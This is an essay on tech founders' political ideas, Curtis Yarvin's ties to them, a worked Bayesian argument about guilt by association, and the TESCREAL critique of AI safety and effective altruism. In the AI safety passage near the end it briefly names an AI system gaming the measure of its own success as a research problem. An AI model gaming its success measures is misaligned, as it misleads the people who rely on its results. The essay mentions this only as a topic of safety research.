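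In September and October 2025, Peter Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who rules the world before its end. The organizers told the audience to keep the talks off the record, but recordings reached *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. Thiel argued that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising "peace and safety", and that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence would accept a single world government to protect them. He named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and a prominent advocate of AI safety as modern examples of the type.

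The lectures are poor evidence that Thiel wants a dictatorship, since he says he fears an all-powerful ruler. They are better evidence of his views on money. According to *The Guardian*, he complained that tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance had made it quite difficult to hide one's wealth, and he saw them as the beginnings of the world state. This fits Winters's idea of wealth defense. Thiel's account also leaves out Palantir. Governments use its software to combine and search records about people, and the same software would be useful to a world state.

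Srinivasan, a former partner at Andreessen's investment firm, has worked out the idea of escape in more detail. In *On Network States*, a chapter of his book *The Network State* (2022), he describes an online community that shares a moral cause, buys property around the world with its members' money, and grows until an existing government recognizes it as a state. Members sign a "social smart contract", a computer program that gives the community's administrator limited power over their digital accounts. After an online trial, a member who misbehaved might lose access to his deposit and be unable to open the community's doors. Ordinary police would deal with violent criminals until the new state won recognition.

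Balaji Srinivasan contrasts a "51% democracy", in which a majority can outvote everyone else, with a "100% democracy", in which everyone has chosen to join and may leave at any time. He allows a community to use either, because he thinks any form of government is legitimate if the governed consent to it. But he insists on a "recognized founder" who should be slow to give power away, an arrangement he compares to dual-class stock. Under his proposal, people who dislike the founder can leave and start a rival society. Unlike Yarvin, he does not propose to put a chief executive in charge of the existing United States.

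The right to leave protects people only if they can use it. Someone whose home, savings and friends are all inside the community would lose a lot by leaving, and a child born there would never have agreed to join. Srinivasan acknowledges part of this problem. He argues that Ford's internal government is nobody else's business because customers and employees can go elsewhere, but he concedes that people can hardly avoid Google and might want "some kind of say" in how it is run. That concession would also apply to many of the platforms in Cohen's theory.

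On a podcast from Andreessen's firm, a16z, Srinivasan and Ben Horowitz compared network states with Shenzhen, the zone where China tried out market rules. The comparison suggests a modest experiment, but the Chinese government created Shenzhen and could have closed it. Srinivasan's call to drive Democrats out of San Francisco was far from peaceful exit, because the city's residents had not agreed to join a network state.

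### Curbing the regulators

Andreessen takes almost no interest in new countries. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) he argues that growth is the source of everything good, and that only technology can sustain it because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He says markets then spread the benefits, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create.

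In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen lists his enemies, which he says are bad ideas rather than bad people. They include "statism, authoritarianism", central planning, monopolies and cartels. He also lists "trust and safety" (the industry's term for removing harmful content), "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, which holds that society should restrain a technology until it is shown to be safe. He attacks credentialed experts as "unelected, and unaccountable", the same complaint that his critics make about him. His views on forms of government are conventional. He thinks America and its allies should be strong because technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace".

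Andreessen also writes that slowing down AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Legislatures often slow down new products, usually because voters are worried about them. If doing so is murder, elected representatives have no right to do it, whatever the voters want. Andreessen never draws that conclusion, but it is the most undemocratic implication of the text, and more troubling than his paraphrase of Marinetti. He calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". David Meyer (2023) replied in *Fortune* the next day that it was both political and utopian, which is hard to dispute since Andreessen names socialism as an enemy.

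Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" ends with a list of "patron saints". It includes Nick Land, a philosopher associated with neoreaction, but also Brad DeLong, an economist who served in Bill Clinton's Treasury, and John Galt, a character in a novel. It also includes James Burnham and Vilfredo Pareto, who both believed that a small elite governs every society, whatever its constitution. Andreessen explained the same idea on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2025, calling it the "iron law of oligarchy": an organized minority always ends up ruling because the majority cannot organize. He offered this as a description of politics. Someone who believes it may still prefer elections as a way to replace one elite with another, but will probably not be shocked by the charge of oligarchy.

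Musk has written no manifesto, and he contradicts himself more often than the others. In 2021 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that government was simply the biggest corporation, with a monopoly on violence. But when he talks about democracy, he usually claims to support it. In November 2024 he and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy argued in the *Journal* that elected officials should run the government and that civil servants had taken over. They wanted Trump to stop enforcing thousands of regulations that, in their view, Congress had never authorized. Beside Trump in the Oval Office in February 2025, Musk asked, "if the bureaucracy's in charge, then what meaning does democracy actually have?"

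The argument has some force, since nobody votes for the officials who write most federal rules. But voters elect Congress as well as the president, and Congress had created and funded the agencies Musk was closing. When judges blocked some of Trump's orders, Musk, himself an unelected official, wrote that impeaching judges was the only way to restore "rule of the people". In this version of democracy, the president speaks for the public, and the courts and legislature get in his way.

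Critics also cite a September 2024 post in which Musk shared an anonymous text arguing that only "high status males" should make a society's decisions, and added "Interesting observation". He has said more in support of the opposite idea. Since 2016 he has recommended direct democracy for settlers on Mars, who would vote on laws themselves, with a lower threshold for repealing a law than for passing one. Although he dislikes regulation, in August 2024 he supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for dangerous abilities.

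### Serving the state

Karp, who has a doctorate in social theory from Frankfurt, makes nearly the opposite case from Thiel. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), he and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, point out that Silicon Valley grew up on military contracts. For a time after the Second World War, all of the Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County. They complain that later founders regarded America as "a dying empire" and put their engineers to work on photo-sharing apps. They think the industry has "an affirmative obligation to support the state" and call for a union of the two, above all in military AI.

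In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on X. Fortune (2026) reported that the post drew 32 million views. The summary opened with the "moral debt" that Silicon Valley owes the country and also covered subjects such as bringing back the military draft. DW's *Palantir* (2026) reported that critics saw evidence of "techno-fascism". Gülen (2026) noted another complaint, that the book was "corporate sales material". Palantir gets more than half of its revenue from governments, so its chief executive has an interest in telling them to buy more software. A hostile critic in *Liberties* nevertheless called it an "admirable goal" to bring the industry's values closer to the country's.

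Karp and Zamiska say they are firmly committed to liberalism and individual rights, and nothing in their argument requires fewer elections. The danger is that it ties a government's legitimacy to results. They write that the public will forgive a ruling class its decadence only if it delivers growth and security, and that democratic governments can keep their legitimacy only by adopting technology faster. Srinivasan also says that "not process but substance" makes a government legitimate. Most democrats would answer that the process matters a great deal, because elections let people dismiss even a government that delivers. A state that could not work without one company's software would also struggle to stand up to that company, as the Pentagon found with Starlink.

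### Plans that conflict

These programs could not all succeed. Karp wants a strong American state with the best engineers inside it, while Srinivasan wants engineers to build communities that could compete with that state. Musk spent months firing the kind of officials Karp's engineers would have to work with. Andreessen considers monopolies an enemy, but Thiel's business book *Zero to One* advises startups to become monopolies or be crushed, as Farrell points out in *Silicon Valley's Reading List Reveals Its Political Ambitions*. Andreessen's firm campaigned against SB 1047, while Musk supported it.

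Thiel and Karp's business interests have evidently mattered more than their theories. They disagree most sharply in their stated views, yet they have worked together at Palantir for more than twenty years. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel still called himself a libertarian who wants "less government, more individual rights", while Palantir was selling software to the government.

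All five think bold builders deserve more freedom than they have, and all have little patience with officials, experts or journalists who get in the way. Apart from Srinivasan's aside about Google, none of them proposes giving the public more say over the companies they run. A critic can fairly call this a common attitude, but it is far from a common plan to end democracy.

### What other founders believed

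Five outspoken men may not represent their industry. The best survey of technology entrepreneurs is *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra. They asked more than 600 founders and company leaders about taxes, health care, social issues, trade, immigration and regulation, including rules on hiring and firing. They put many of the same questions to campaign donors and the general public. Some questions tested gut feelings about markets, such as whether it is fair to raise a price when demand goes up.

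The entrepreneurs were liberal on most subjects. Large majorities favored higher taxes on the rich, help for the poor and universal health care, and most rejected the libertarian idea that government should provide little more than defense and police. But they were about as conservative as Republican donors on regulation. They wanted it to be easier to fire workers and hoped unions would lose influence. Few other rich people held this combination of views. Self-interest did not seem to be the only cause, since computer science students leaned the same way before they had companies to protect.

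The survey dates from 2017, before the industry's political turn, and most of the respondents were far poorer than Musk or Zuckerberg. Its questions were more about policies than about democracy itself. Still, the results contradict the idea that typical founders of that time were secretly hostile to the state, since they wanted the government to tax them more.

More recent evidence comes mainly from donations. Musk accounts for much of the industry's shift toward Republicans, and the companies' employees have not followed. In September 2024 Reuters reported that employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and their families had given Kamala Harris $2.16 million, almost forty times as much as they gave Trump. Hundreds of investors signed a "VCs for Kamala" pledge that summer. But donations are a poor guide to beliefs. A founder who liked welfare and disliked regulation in 2017 could have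 switched parties in 2024 without changing his views, because regulation had become the more pressing issue for his business.

### Why they say they moved right

Marc Andreessen voted for Clinton in 2016. In January 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat about "the Deal", an old understanding that a founder who built a company, paid his taxes and gave his fortune to charity would earn the approval of respectable Democrats. He said the party's young activists broke the Deal in the 2010s by treating business, technology and even philanthropy as suspect, and that the Biden administration then went after crypto companies and set out to control AI. On a podcast in July 2024, he and Ben Horowitz had raised a more concrete grievance, Biden's proposal to tax the richest households on the rise in value of shares they had not sold. Investors who hold startup shares for years would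 have owed tax on money they had not received.

Andreessen has also said repeatedly that Biden officials told him that spring that they would allow only two or three AI companies to exist. Biden's aides have disputed this. In July 2024 the Commerce Department recommended against restricting AI models that anyone can download, which small companies rely on, so the government's published policy differed from the plan he described. Horowitz later gave money to Harris, an old friend, which suggests that even inside the firm the grievances were not overwhelming.

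Musk wrote in May 2022 that he had voted for Democrats because they were mostly "the kindness party", but that they had become the party of "division & hate". He had complained when the White House left Tesla out of a 2021 event for electric-car makers. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan in January 2025 that Biden officials had screamed and cursed at Meta's staff over posts about Covid vaccines.

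These accounts are all self-serving but plausible, and the politics in them is mostly about taxes, regulation and wounded pride. An essay in The Argument, a liberal magazine, warns against reading everyone this way. It argues that Thiel's hostility to established institutions is sincere, and that for some technologists on the right, populism is "the whole point". Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley, told the magazine that others in the same circle seemed embarrassed and in retreat after a year of Trump.

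### The case for a governing class

The essayist Tanner Greer offers a more ambitious defense than the founders do, starting with what they read. In *The Silicon Valley Canon*, published on his blog, The Scholar's Stage, he joked that people in Washington never read books and only write them, whereas San Francisco gives prestige to people who read. He reproduced a list compiled by Patrick Collison, the co-founder of the payments company Stripe, of more than forty works that Collison thought covered the Valley's main ideas. The list includes *The Sovereign Individual*, the book at the center of Durán's theory, as well as *The Whole Earth Catalog*, a biography of Theodore Roosevelt and *Seeing Like a State*, an anarchist anthropologist's study of how grand government plans fail. Greer thinks founders read biographies to find great men to imitate, which is the use Plutarch intended for his.

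That makes any one book a weak guide to what the founders want. Farrell thinks the reading has less to do with ideas than Greer believes. In *Silicon Valley is an aristocratic culture*, he argues that talking well about certain books helps a founder look to investors like the right sort of person, and that Greer has accepted the Valley's "self-generated mythology of disruption and rebellion". Blake Smith discussed the same list in "The Education of the Broligarchy", an essay for the magazine *Colossus* that RealClearBooks featured in January 2026. Smith marveled that leaders with so much power could not keep San Francisco livable. He also teased that the academics who scorn these leaders want a government headed by "a proper set of intellectuals (i.e., by us)".

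Greer went further in a review of Karp's book for the journal *American Affairs*. In his *Book Notes* on the review, he wrote that a "techno-nationalist elite" governed America between 1870 and 1930. Northern industrialists, bankers, engineers and politicians had come together during the Civil War and built railroads, universities and boarding schools, and passed their values on to their sons. Greer complains that today's founders are "not properly ambitious". According to Kabaservice's summary of the argument in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment* (2026), they could become such an elite if they committed themselves to a political coalition and founded lasting institutions.

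In this defense, Greer concedes much of what critics allege. He accepts that a small, rich group could shape the country for decades, and he thinks it could do so well. In Aristotle's terms, he is asking the oligarchs to become aristocrats. Geoff Kabaservice, a historian of American elites at the Niskanen Center, a moderate think tank in Washington, doubts that the old elite was as united or as admirable as Greer says. Its companies competed viciously, and Populists, Progressives and labor unions fought it almost from the start. Even members of the same family sometimes disagreed. When Amory Houghton, the president of Corning Glass Works, refused to hire a trained chemist, his sons hired one behind his back.

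Kabaservice prefers the establishment of 1940 to 1970, which had lived through the Depression and the war and let in more talented outsiders. He also warns that founders who tie themselves to one party, as Greer recommends, will provoke a backlash. Greer's model elite had an advantage over today's founders because it worked through a Republican Party that won most presidential elections between 1870 and 1930, so voters had repeated chances to approve or reject its program.

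## Do ties to Curtis Yarvin show what the founders want?

None of the five founders proposes abolishing elections in his own texts. Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and blogger, has argued since 2007 that the United States should replace its elected government with a monarch. Thiel's investment firm funded Yarvin's company, and Vice President Vance has cited Yarvin by name, so critics often attribute his plan to the founders. Defenders call this guilt by association, judging the founders by the people they know, read or fund without enough evidence about the founders themselves. Most of the ties are real, but people disagree about what we can infer from them.

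### A king with a board of directors

Yarvin dropped out of a computer science doctorate at Berkeley and began blogging under the name Mencius Moldbug. In 2008 he posted a 120,000-word "open letter" to progressives that blamed most of the world's ills on egalitarianism, according to The New Yorker's *Autocracy Now!* (2025). His readers became the core of neoreaction, an online movement that wants to replace democracy with a state run like a company. The movement is also known as the "Dark Enlightenment", a phrase from the British philosopher Nick Land.

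Yarvin calls the universities and the press "the cathedral". Nobody directs it, but he thinks its members always come to agree because they get ahead by promoting ideas that justify the power of people like themselves. Politicians and officials, he thinks, then follow their lead. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* traces much of this to James Burnham, whom Andreessen also admires. Like Burnham, Yarvin believes that a small elite rules every country, so he too calls the present American system an oligarchy. He thinks the only choice is between a bureaucracy, in which nobody takes responsibility, and a monarchy, in which one person does.

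His plan for getting there is to "Retire All Government Employees", or RAGE. In 2008 he suggested letting every civil servant retire on full pay, and predicted that nine out of ten would gladly accept. A chief executive with complete power would then build a new government. In a 2022 essay he wrote that a president should "respect" the opinions of Congress and the courts, but made clear that this did not mean obeying them. Eventually he would like the world divided into thousands of small countries, each owned by a corporation that could ignore its residents' opinions, though unhappy residents could move.

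Yarvin proposes that a secret board of directors could replace a king who was cruel or mad. It is unclear who would choose the board, but he has suggested that airline pilots could manage the change of regime, a detail that O'Connell (2025), in *What a surprise to learn this powerful wizard of the Dark Enlightenment*, took from the *New Yorker* profile. The economist Luigi Zingales made a more serious objection on Chicago Booth Review's podcast *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025). He argued that a company has to treat its customers well because they can buy from someone else, but people cannot easily change countries. He also said that his native Italy had put a successful businessman, Silvio Berlusconi, in charge, and that Berlusconi governed terribly.

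Yarvin's views have also changed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moldbug Sold Out*, he originally classed fascism and communism with democracy, as systems in which groups fight for power in a half-lawless society, and thought a populist dictatorship would end in disaster. But in August 2026 he published a long essay calling for "grand politics", in which the old rules no longer apply and a monarchy can take their place. A founder who liked his writing in 2010 may have been agreeing with an argument against strongmen.

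### From the blog to the White House

The fullest account of Yarvin's connections is *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*, a May 2025 *Washington Post* article by Jamison and Dwoskin. They report that Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested $250,000 in Tlon, a company Yarvin started in 2013 to develop a computing platform called Urbit. The figure comes from Yarvin, and the firm declined to comment. Other early investors included Andreessen's firm and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and is now best known for funding AI safety. Tallinn is not known to sympathize with monarchy, which suggests that people could invest in Yarvin's software without sharing his politics.

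Thiel and Yarvin are also friends. In emails that BuzzFeed News published, Yarvin wrote that he had watched the 2016 election results at Thiel's house, that he had been "coaching Thiel", and that Thiel was "fully enlightened". In December 2017 Thiel bought a portrait of Yarvin at an Auckland gallery and gave it to him, according to Barton Gellman's 2023 profile in *The Atlantic*, which the blog Balloon Juice excerpted. The portrait is good evidence of affection. The emails are weaker evidence because Yarvin was boasting about a famous friend, and the political philosopher Danielle Allen, who has debated him, doubts that he describes even his own views reliably.

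Thiel has called Yarvin an "interesting and powerful" historian but has also said he doesn't think Yarvin's ideas would work in practice, according to The Preamble's *Peter Thiel Doesn't Believe in Democracy*. Thiel also didn't get his doubts about democracy from Yarvin. He published them in April 2009, and Yarvin then defended him online. Durán told Fresh Air that the two met some time after that.

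Vance's words are more explicit. He told a right-wing podcast in 2021 that "this guy, Curtis Yarvin" had written about some of the problems he was discussing. He said that if Trump won again, Trump should fire every mid-level bureaucrat, "replace them with our people" and, if the courts objected, dare the chief justice to enforce the ruling. Blake Masters, whose Senate campaign Thiel was also funding, cited RAGE too. In these remarks both men publicly endorsed mass dismissals, and Vance endorsed defying the courts, but neither endorsed monarchy. Vance's version also differs from that of Yarvin, who says an American monarch would have to stand above the parties. Vance had a more obvious model in Schedule F, an order Trump signed in October 2020 that would have made it much easier to fire tens of thousands of civil servants.

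Vance's remarks are evidence about Thiel only if Thiel backed him because of them. Thiel gave more than $35 million to 16 Republican candidates for Congress in that election cycle, and Jamison and Dwoskin connect only two of them, Vance and Masters, with Yarvin. Those two received most of the money, but they were also the two who had worked for Thiel, which could explain his support.

Andreessen has called Yarvin a friend and has cited his ideas. In the weeks before Trump's inauguration, Yarvin sent Andreessen an extract from the diary of one of Franklin Roosevelt's cabinet secretaries, to show how a president could run the government like a chief executive. Critics also point to Andreessen's manifesto, which borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land. Land has written that democracy "is doom itself", but he used "techno-capital machine" to describe how technology and markets drive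 each other on. Andreessen used it in the same sense, in a text that also praises liberal democracies. The borrowed phrase is evidence that he reads Land and likes growth, but not that he shares Land's view of democracy.

DOGE's connection to Yarvin is through its staff. Two people who had advised DOGE spoke to the *Post* on condition of anonymity. One said that Yarvin had given "the most crisp articulation" of what the group wanted, which was to weaken an alliance of media, universities and government. One of them called it "an open secret" that all the people making policy had read him. According to the same article, Yarvin was not advising DOGE directly and said he had never met Musk. People who know Musk told the reporters that he acted so forcefully because he thought the government was deeply broken. In July 2025, *The New York Times* reported that Musk and Yarvin had been in contact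 about Musk's plan for a new political party, but Musk had left the government by then.

### A blueprint or an excuse

Durán makes the strongest claims about these links. In *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* (July 2024), he wrote that Yarvin had inspired both Vance and Thiel. The next spring, the San Francisco radio station KQED summarized his view that Musk, Thiel and the investor David Sacks were following a playbook by far-right thinkers. In *Curtis Yarvin Fears His Authoritarian Fantasy Is Flopping* (April 2025), published in his newsletter, The Nerd Reich, he wrote that the demolition of the government came "straight out of" Yarvin. In his account, the donors and Vance carried the ideas to Washington, and he doesn't claim that Trump reads Yarvin.

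Some scholars also think Yarvin's influence is real. Allen told the *Post* there was "no question" that his work was a blueprint for DOGE. In *Reactionary Bricolage*, published in *Theory, Culture and Society*, Rosenberg (2026) treats Yarvin's influence on powerful figures in the administration as a reason to study him.

The best-known evidence for the strong reading is an anonymous remark in the *Washington Post*, "Yarvin is the brain". Durán's newsletter, The Nerd Reich, used it in the headline *'Yarvin is the brain' behind DOGE, Washington Post reports*. But the speaker had just denied that Andreessen, Sacks, Musk, Vance and Trump sat around a dinner table and decided to put Yarvin's ideas into practice. "It's more like, Yarvin is the brain," the person added. The speaker seems to mean that Yarvin put a shared mood into words, not that he wrote a plan.

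The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay is the most direct of the skeptics. In *High Priest of the Dark Enlightenment*, an essay for *The Hedgehog Review*, Barba-Kay (2025) called the evidence that anyone in the administration was trying to carry out Yarvin's program "scant and exaggerated". He still considers Yarvin important, because he thinks Yarvin invented an ironic, contemptuous style of online politics that some current policymakers have copied.

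The journalist Max Read thinks reporters often get the direction of influence backwards. He argued in *Is Curtis Yarvin influential* (January 2025) that Thiel wants power anyway and that Yarvin provides "intellectual cover". Ava Kofman, who wrote the *New Yorker* profile, takes Yarvin's influence much more seriously. But she too said, in the *New Yorker* podcast *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), that he gets many of his ideas from conversations with powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. If so, his blog may resemble their opinions partly because he is repeating them.

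Some of Yarvin's plan matches what happened, as the blueprint theory would predict, but the matching policies also have other precedents. Yarvin wanted mass departures from the civil service, and in 2025 the government offered its employees several months' pay to resign. He wanted an end to foreign aid, and the administration closed USAID. But buyouts are common in business, and Musk had made Twitter's employees a similar offer in 2022, under the same subject line, "Fork in the Road". Trump had proposed deep cuts to foreign aid in his first term, and Read points out that conservatives have been complaining about bureaucracy and waste for forty years.

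Other parts don't match. Yarvin did not care about saving money, which was DOGE's stated purpose. He wanted to win scientists over with bigger grants and less paperwork, while the administration froze their funding and fired many of them. In March 2025 he gave the administration a C-minus, and he later compared DOGE to an orchestra of chimpanzees trying to play Wagner.

Matches with Yarvin's ideas are the best evidence of his influence when nobody else has proposed the same thing. If Trump had put airline pilots in charge of the transition, as Yarvin proposed, we could be fairly sure the idea came from Yarvin. The closest actual match is the DOGE adviser's use of the word "cathedral", which is strong evidence that the adviser had read Yarvin and agreed with some of his diagnosis, but little evidence of what Musk wanted.

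The Bulwark takes a position in between, arguing that Yarvin devised no master plan but gave Silicon Valley investors a "permission structure", a set of reasons that made it respectable to support Trump and tolerate his authoritarian side. This seems to fit the evidence best. The historian Joshua Tait similarly told the *Post* that DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, but that Yarvin had spent years building a justification for it.

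Supporters of the strong reading could answer that the choice of excuse is revealing. A rich man who wants lower taxes and fewer regulators can find respectable arguments in Milton Friedman. If he prefers a writer who wants a dictator, he at least doesn't find dictatorship disgusting. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that he wants a dictatorship.

### What a reading list can prove

Durán calls his work "largely a survey" of what the technology billionaires "have been reading, thinking and saying", in a passage quoted by China Heritage, a website that follows his writing. He adds that if we understand what they believe, we can understand where they want to take us.

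Durán's case is strong where it rests on what the men have said, but what they read is a much poorer guide to what they believe. Yarvin's two newsletters had a combined total of nearly 61,000 subscribers in 2025, and some of his closest readers oppose him. Durán and the journalist Zack Beauchamp have both spent years studying him. *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin* (Beauchamp 2026), published after this year's midterm elections, concludes that his ideas have no substance. A survey of what billionaires read also needs a comparison, such as how many founders have read Yarvin and thought he was a crank.

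Scott Alexander's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says Yarvin gets attention because people who disliked the technology industry wanted to call it right-wing. That was difficult when its employees leaned ten to one toward the Democrats, so Yarvin, who worked in technology and was on the far right, was a convenient example. Alexander is right about the employees' politics, but critics of the founders are talking about the owners.

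### How much is a tie worth?

A tie like this is evidence that a person holds a view only if people who hold the view are more likely to have the tie than people who don't. Otherwise it is worthless as evidence for the view, however bad it looks. The first probability divided by the second is called the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes's theorem, the odds that the person holds the view, given the tie, are the starting odds multiplied by this ratio.

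The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 founders, or 5 percent, hold an extreme view. Of those 100, 90 percent have funded or read the view's best-known author, and 50 percent have endorsed the view in public. Of the other 1,900, 30 percent have funded or read him, because he is a friend of a friend, has a software company or is notorious, and 1 percent have publicly endorsed the view, perhaps as a joke or to please an audience.

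| | Hold the view (100) | Do not (1,900) | Chance that a founder in this row holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded or read the author | 90 | 570 | 90 of 660, about 14% |
| Did neither | 10 | 1,330 | 10 of 1,340, under 1% |
| Publicly endorsed the view | 50 | 19 | 50 of 69, about 72% |

Ninety percent of the founders who hold the view have the tie, and so do 30 percent of those who don't. The second group is much larger because far more founders don't hold the view. A founder with the tie is about three times as likely to hold the view as a founder picked at random, but he still probably doesn't hold it. A public endorsement is better evidence, even though half of the believers never make one, because people seldom endorse a view they disagree with.

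The tie is still some evidence, because it raises the chance from 5 percent to 14, so dismissing it entirely as guilt by association is also a mistake. Someone deciding which founders to look at more closely would be right to start with those who have ties.

The result also depends on the starting figure. If 20 percent of the founders held the view instead of 5 percent, the same tie would raise the chance to about 43 percent. A higher starting figure is reasonable for Thiel because, before he met Yarvin, he had written an essay saying that freedom and democracy were incompatible.

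The rule also applies to denials. Suppose 90 percent of people who reject the view would say, as Thiel did, that it wouldn't work in practice, and half of those who secretly hold it would say the same. His statement would then lower the chance that he holds the view from 43 percent to about 29 percent. Yarvin has claimed that Thiel "just plays it very carefully". If Yarvin is right, we should give Thiel's denial less weight, perhaps none. But the denial would be evidence that Thiel holds the view only if believers were more likely than other people to deny it.

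Vance's podcast remarks are close to proof that in 2021 he wanted mass dismissals and would have defied the courts to get them, but they are weak evidence that he wanted a king, because many Republicans who want to fire bureaucrats would be appalled by one. Vox's *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger* noted that few people on the right say they support Yarvin's whole program, although several prominent ones have adopted parts of it.

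### Patronage and friendship

Critics reasonably reply that Thiel did more than read a blog. He invested in Yarvin's company, had him over on election night, bought his portrait and stayed friends with him for years. Durán calls Thiel an important "promoter and funder" of Yarvin's work. Most people who disagree with a writer's central idea don't do these things for him, so the 30 percent in the example is much too high for a relationship like this.

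The critics are right that a long friendship is stronger evidence than a single investment. If three ties were independent, and each were three times as likely among founders who share Yarvin's views as among those who don't, together they would raise a 5 percent chance that a founder shares those views to about 59 percent. But these ties are not independent, because someone who likes Yarvin's company, for whatever reason, may well invest in his business, invite him to parties and buy him presents. Once we know that they are friends, the portrait adds very little evidence.

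Thiel's friends don't always share his politics. He has known Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the Democratic Party's biggest donors, since college, which is longer than he has known Yarvin. Nobody infers from that friendship that Thiel is a Democrat. The comparison isn't perfect, since Thiel's published views are much closer to Yarvin's than to Hoffman's, but here again the evidence of his politics comes from those published views.

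Thiel's patronage also matters regardless of what he believes. Durán says that nobody should ever have heard of Yarvin, and that Yarvin met people like Andreessen through Thiel. If so, Thiel helped a man who wants to abolish democracy find powerful readers, and he can be criticized for that even if he thinks Yarvin's ideas are unworkable. The evidence for this charge is better than the evidence that Thiel wants a monarchy, but it is limited. The only money the *Post* reported was for software, and $250,000 is a small investment for a firm like Founders Fund.

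Critics who are sure that Yarvin influences the founders can mistake weak evidence for confirmation. Yarvin has recently been saying that it is time to leave the country, and Durán told Fresh Air that Thiel "appears to be taking his advice" because he had bought a $12 million house in Argentina. But Thiel became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011, long before Yarvin was giving that advice, and Argentina's president is a libertarian. Someone with Thiel's tastes might well buy that house without any prompting from Yarvin.

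The rule also favors some founders. Jamison and Dwoskin report no link between Yarvin and Zuckerberg, Bezos or Altman. In the invented example, a founder with no tie has less than a 1 percent chance of holding the view. Critics who count Thiel's friendship with Yarvin against him should also count the lack of a tie in these three men's favor, at least on the question of monarchy.

Durán has stronger evidence in the projects some founders have funded directly. Yarvin's small corporate countries resemble the settlements financed by Pronomos Capital, a venture fund that Durán says is backed by Thiel and Andreessen. One of them, Próspera, is on an island in Honduras and has its own regulations. The Honduran legislature repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and the country's supreme court later declared them unconstitutional. The company behind Próspera responded with an international arbitration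 claim against Honduras for almost $11 billion. Companies often bring such claims when a government cancels a deal, and the backers may never have discussed this one. Still, if the claim succeeds, Honduras would pay heavily for its elected legislature's decision to repeal the law. We can weigh that evidence without knowing whether Yarvin influenced anyone involved.

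## Are AI safety and effective altruism part of the same bloc?

Critics have also extended the oligarchy framing to a quite different group because of its ties to technology billionaires. This group wants governments to regulate AI or to stop companies from building its most powerful forms. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI. Much of its funding has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Several technology billionaires have funded both, and some also invested early in leading AI companies.

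AI safety and effective altruism overlap but are distinct. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that a machine much smarter than people might wipe them out. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" turned that fear into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure of its own success. *Mind the Gap!* says that effective altruism has heavily influenced the field's course since then. But *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that people often define the field by catastrophe alone, when a broader definition would cover any harm from AI. Under that definition, an engineer who tests a medical chatbot for dangerous advice works in AI safety, even if she has no connection to effective altruism.

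### Seven ideologies

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the most influential argument that all these people belong together. Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, when a dispute over a research paper ended her job. (She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.) She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR. Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they see as one bundle, and the online journal *First Monday* published their paper in April 2024. The letters stand for:

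- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go far beyond the present limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropianism, the first organized transhumanist movement, which began in the late 1980s.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to understand.
- Cosmism, which in its modern form foresees humans merging with machines and spreading through space.
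- Rationalism, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong and tries to reason better.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* identifies four features in all seven ideologies, according to a summary by Jaiswal (2025). One is a common ancestry in eugenics. The followers of Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to improve people within one generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves, as an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

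The other three features are a belief in coming utopia or apocalypse, the survival of the old eugenicists' prejudices, and great influence in the technology industry. As an example of prejudice, Torres cites a 1990s email to the Extropians' mailing list in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Bostrom apologized in 2023 for using a racial slur, but Torres says he did not withdraw the claim. As evidence of influence, the paper lists eight current or former billionaires who hold these views or share the same vision of the future: Musk, Thiel, Altman, Andreessen, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the crypto entrepreneur now in prison for fraud.

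Gebru and Torres conclude that this bundle of ideas drives the race to build general AI, meaning a system that could do almost any intellectual task. They add that many people in the race don't share these ideas. They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on where the ideas came from. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, but they can't properly test one meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do.

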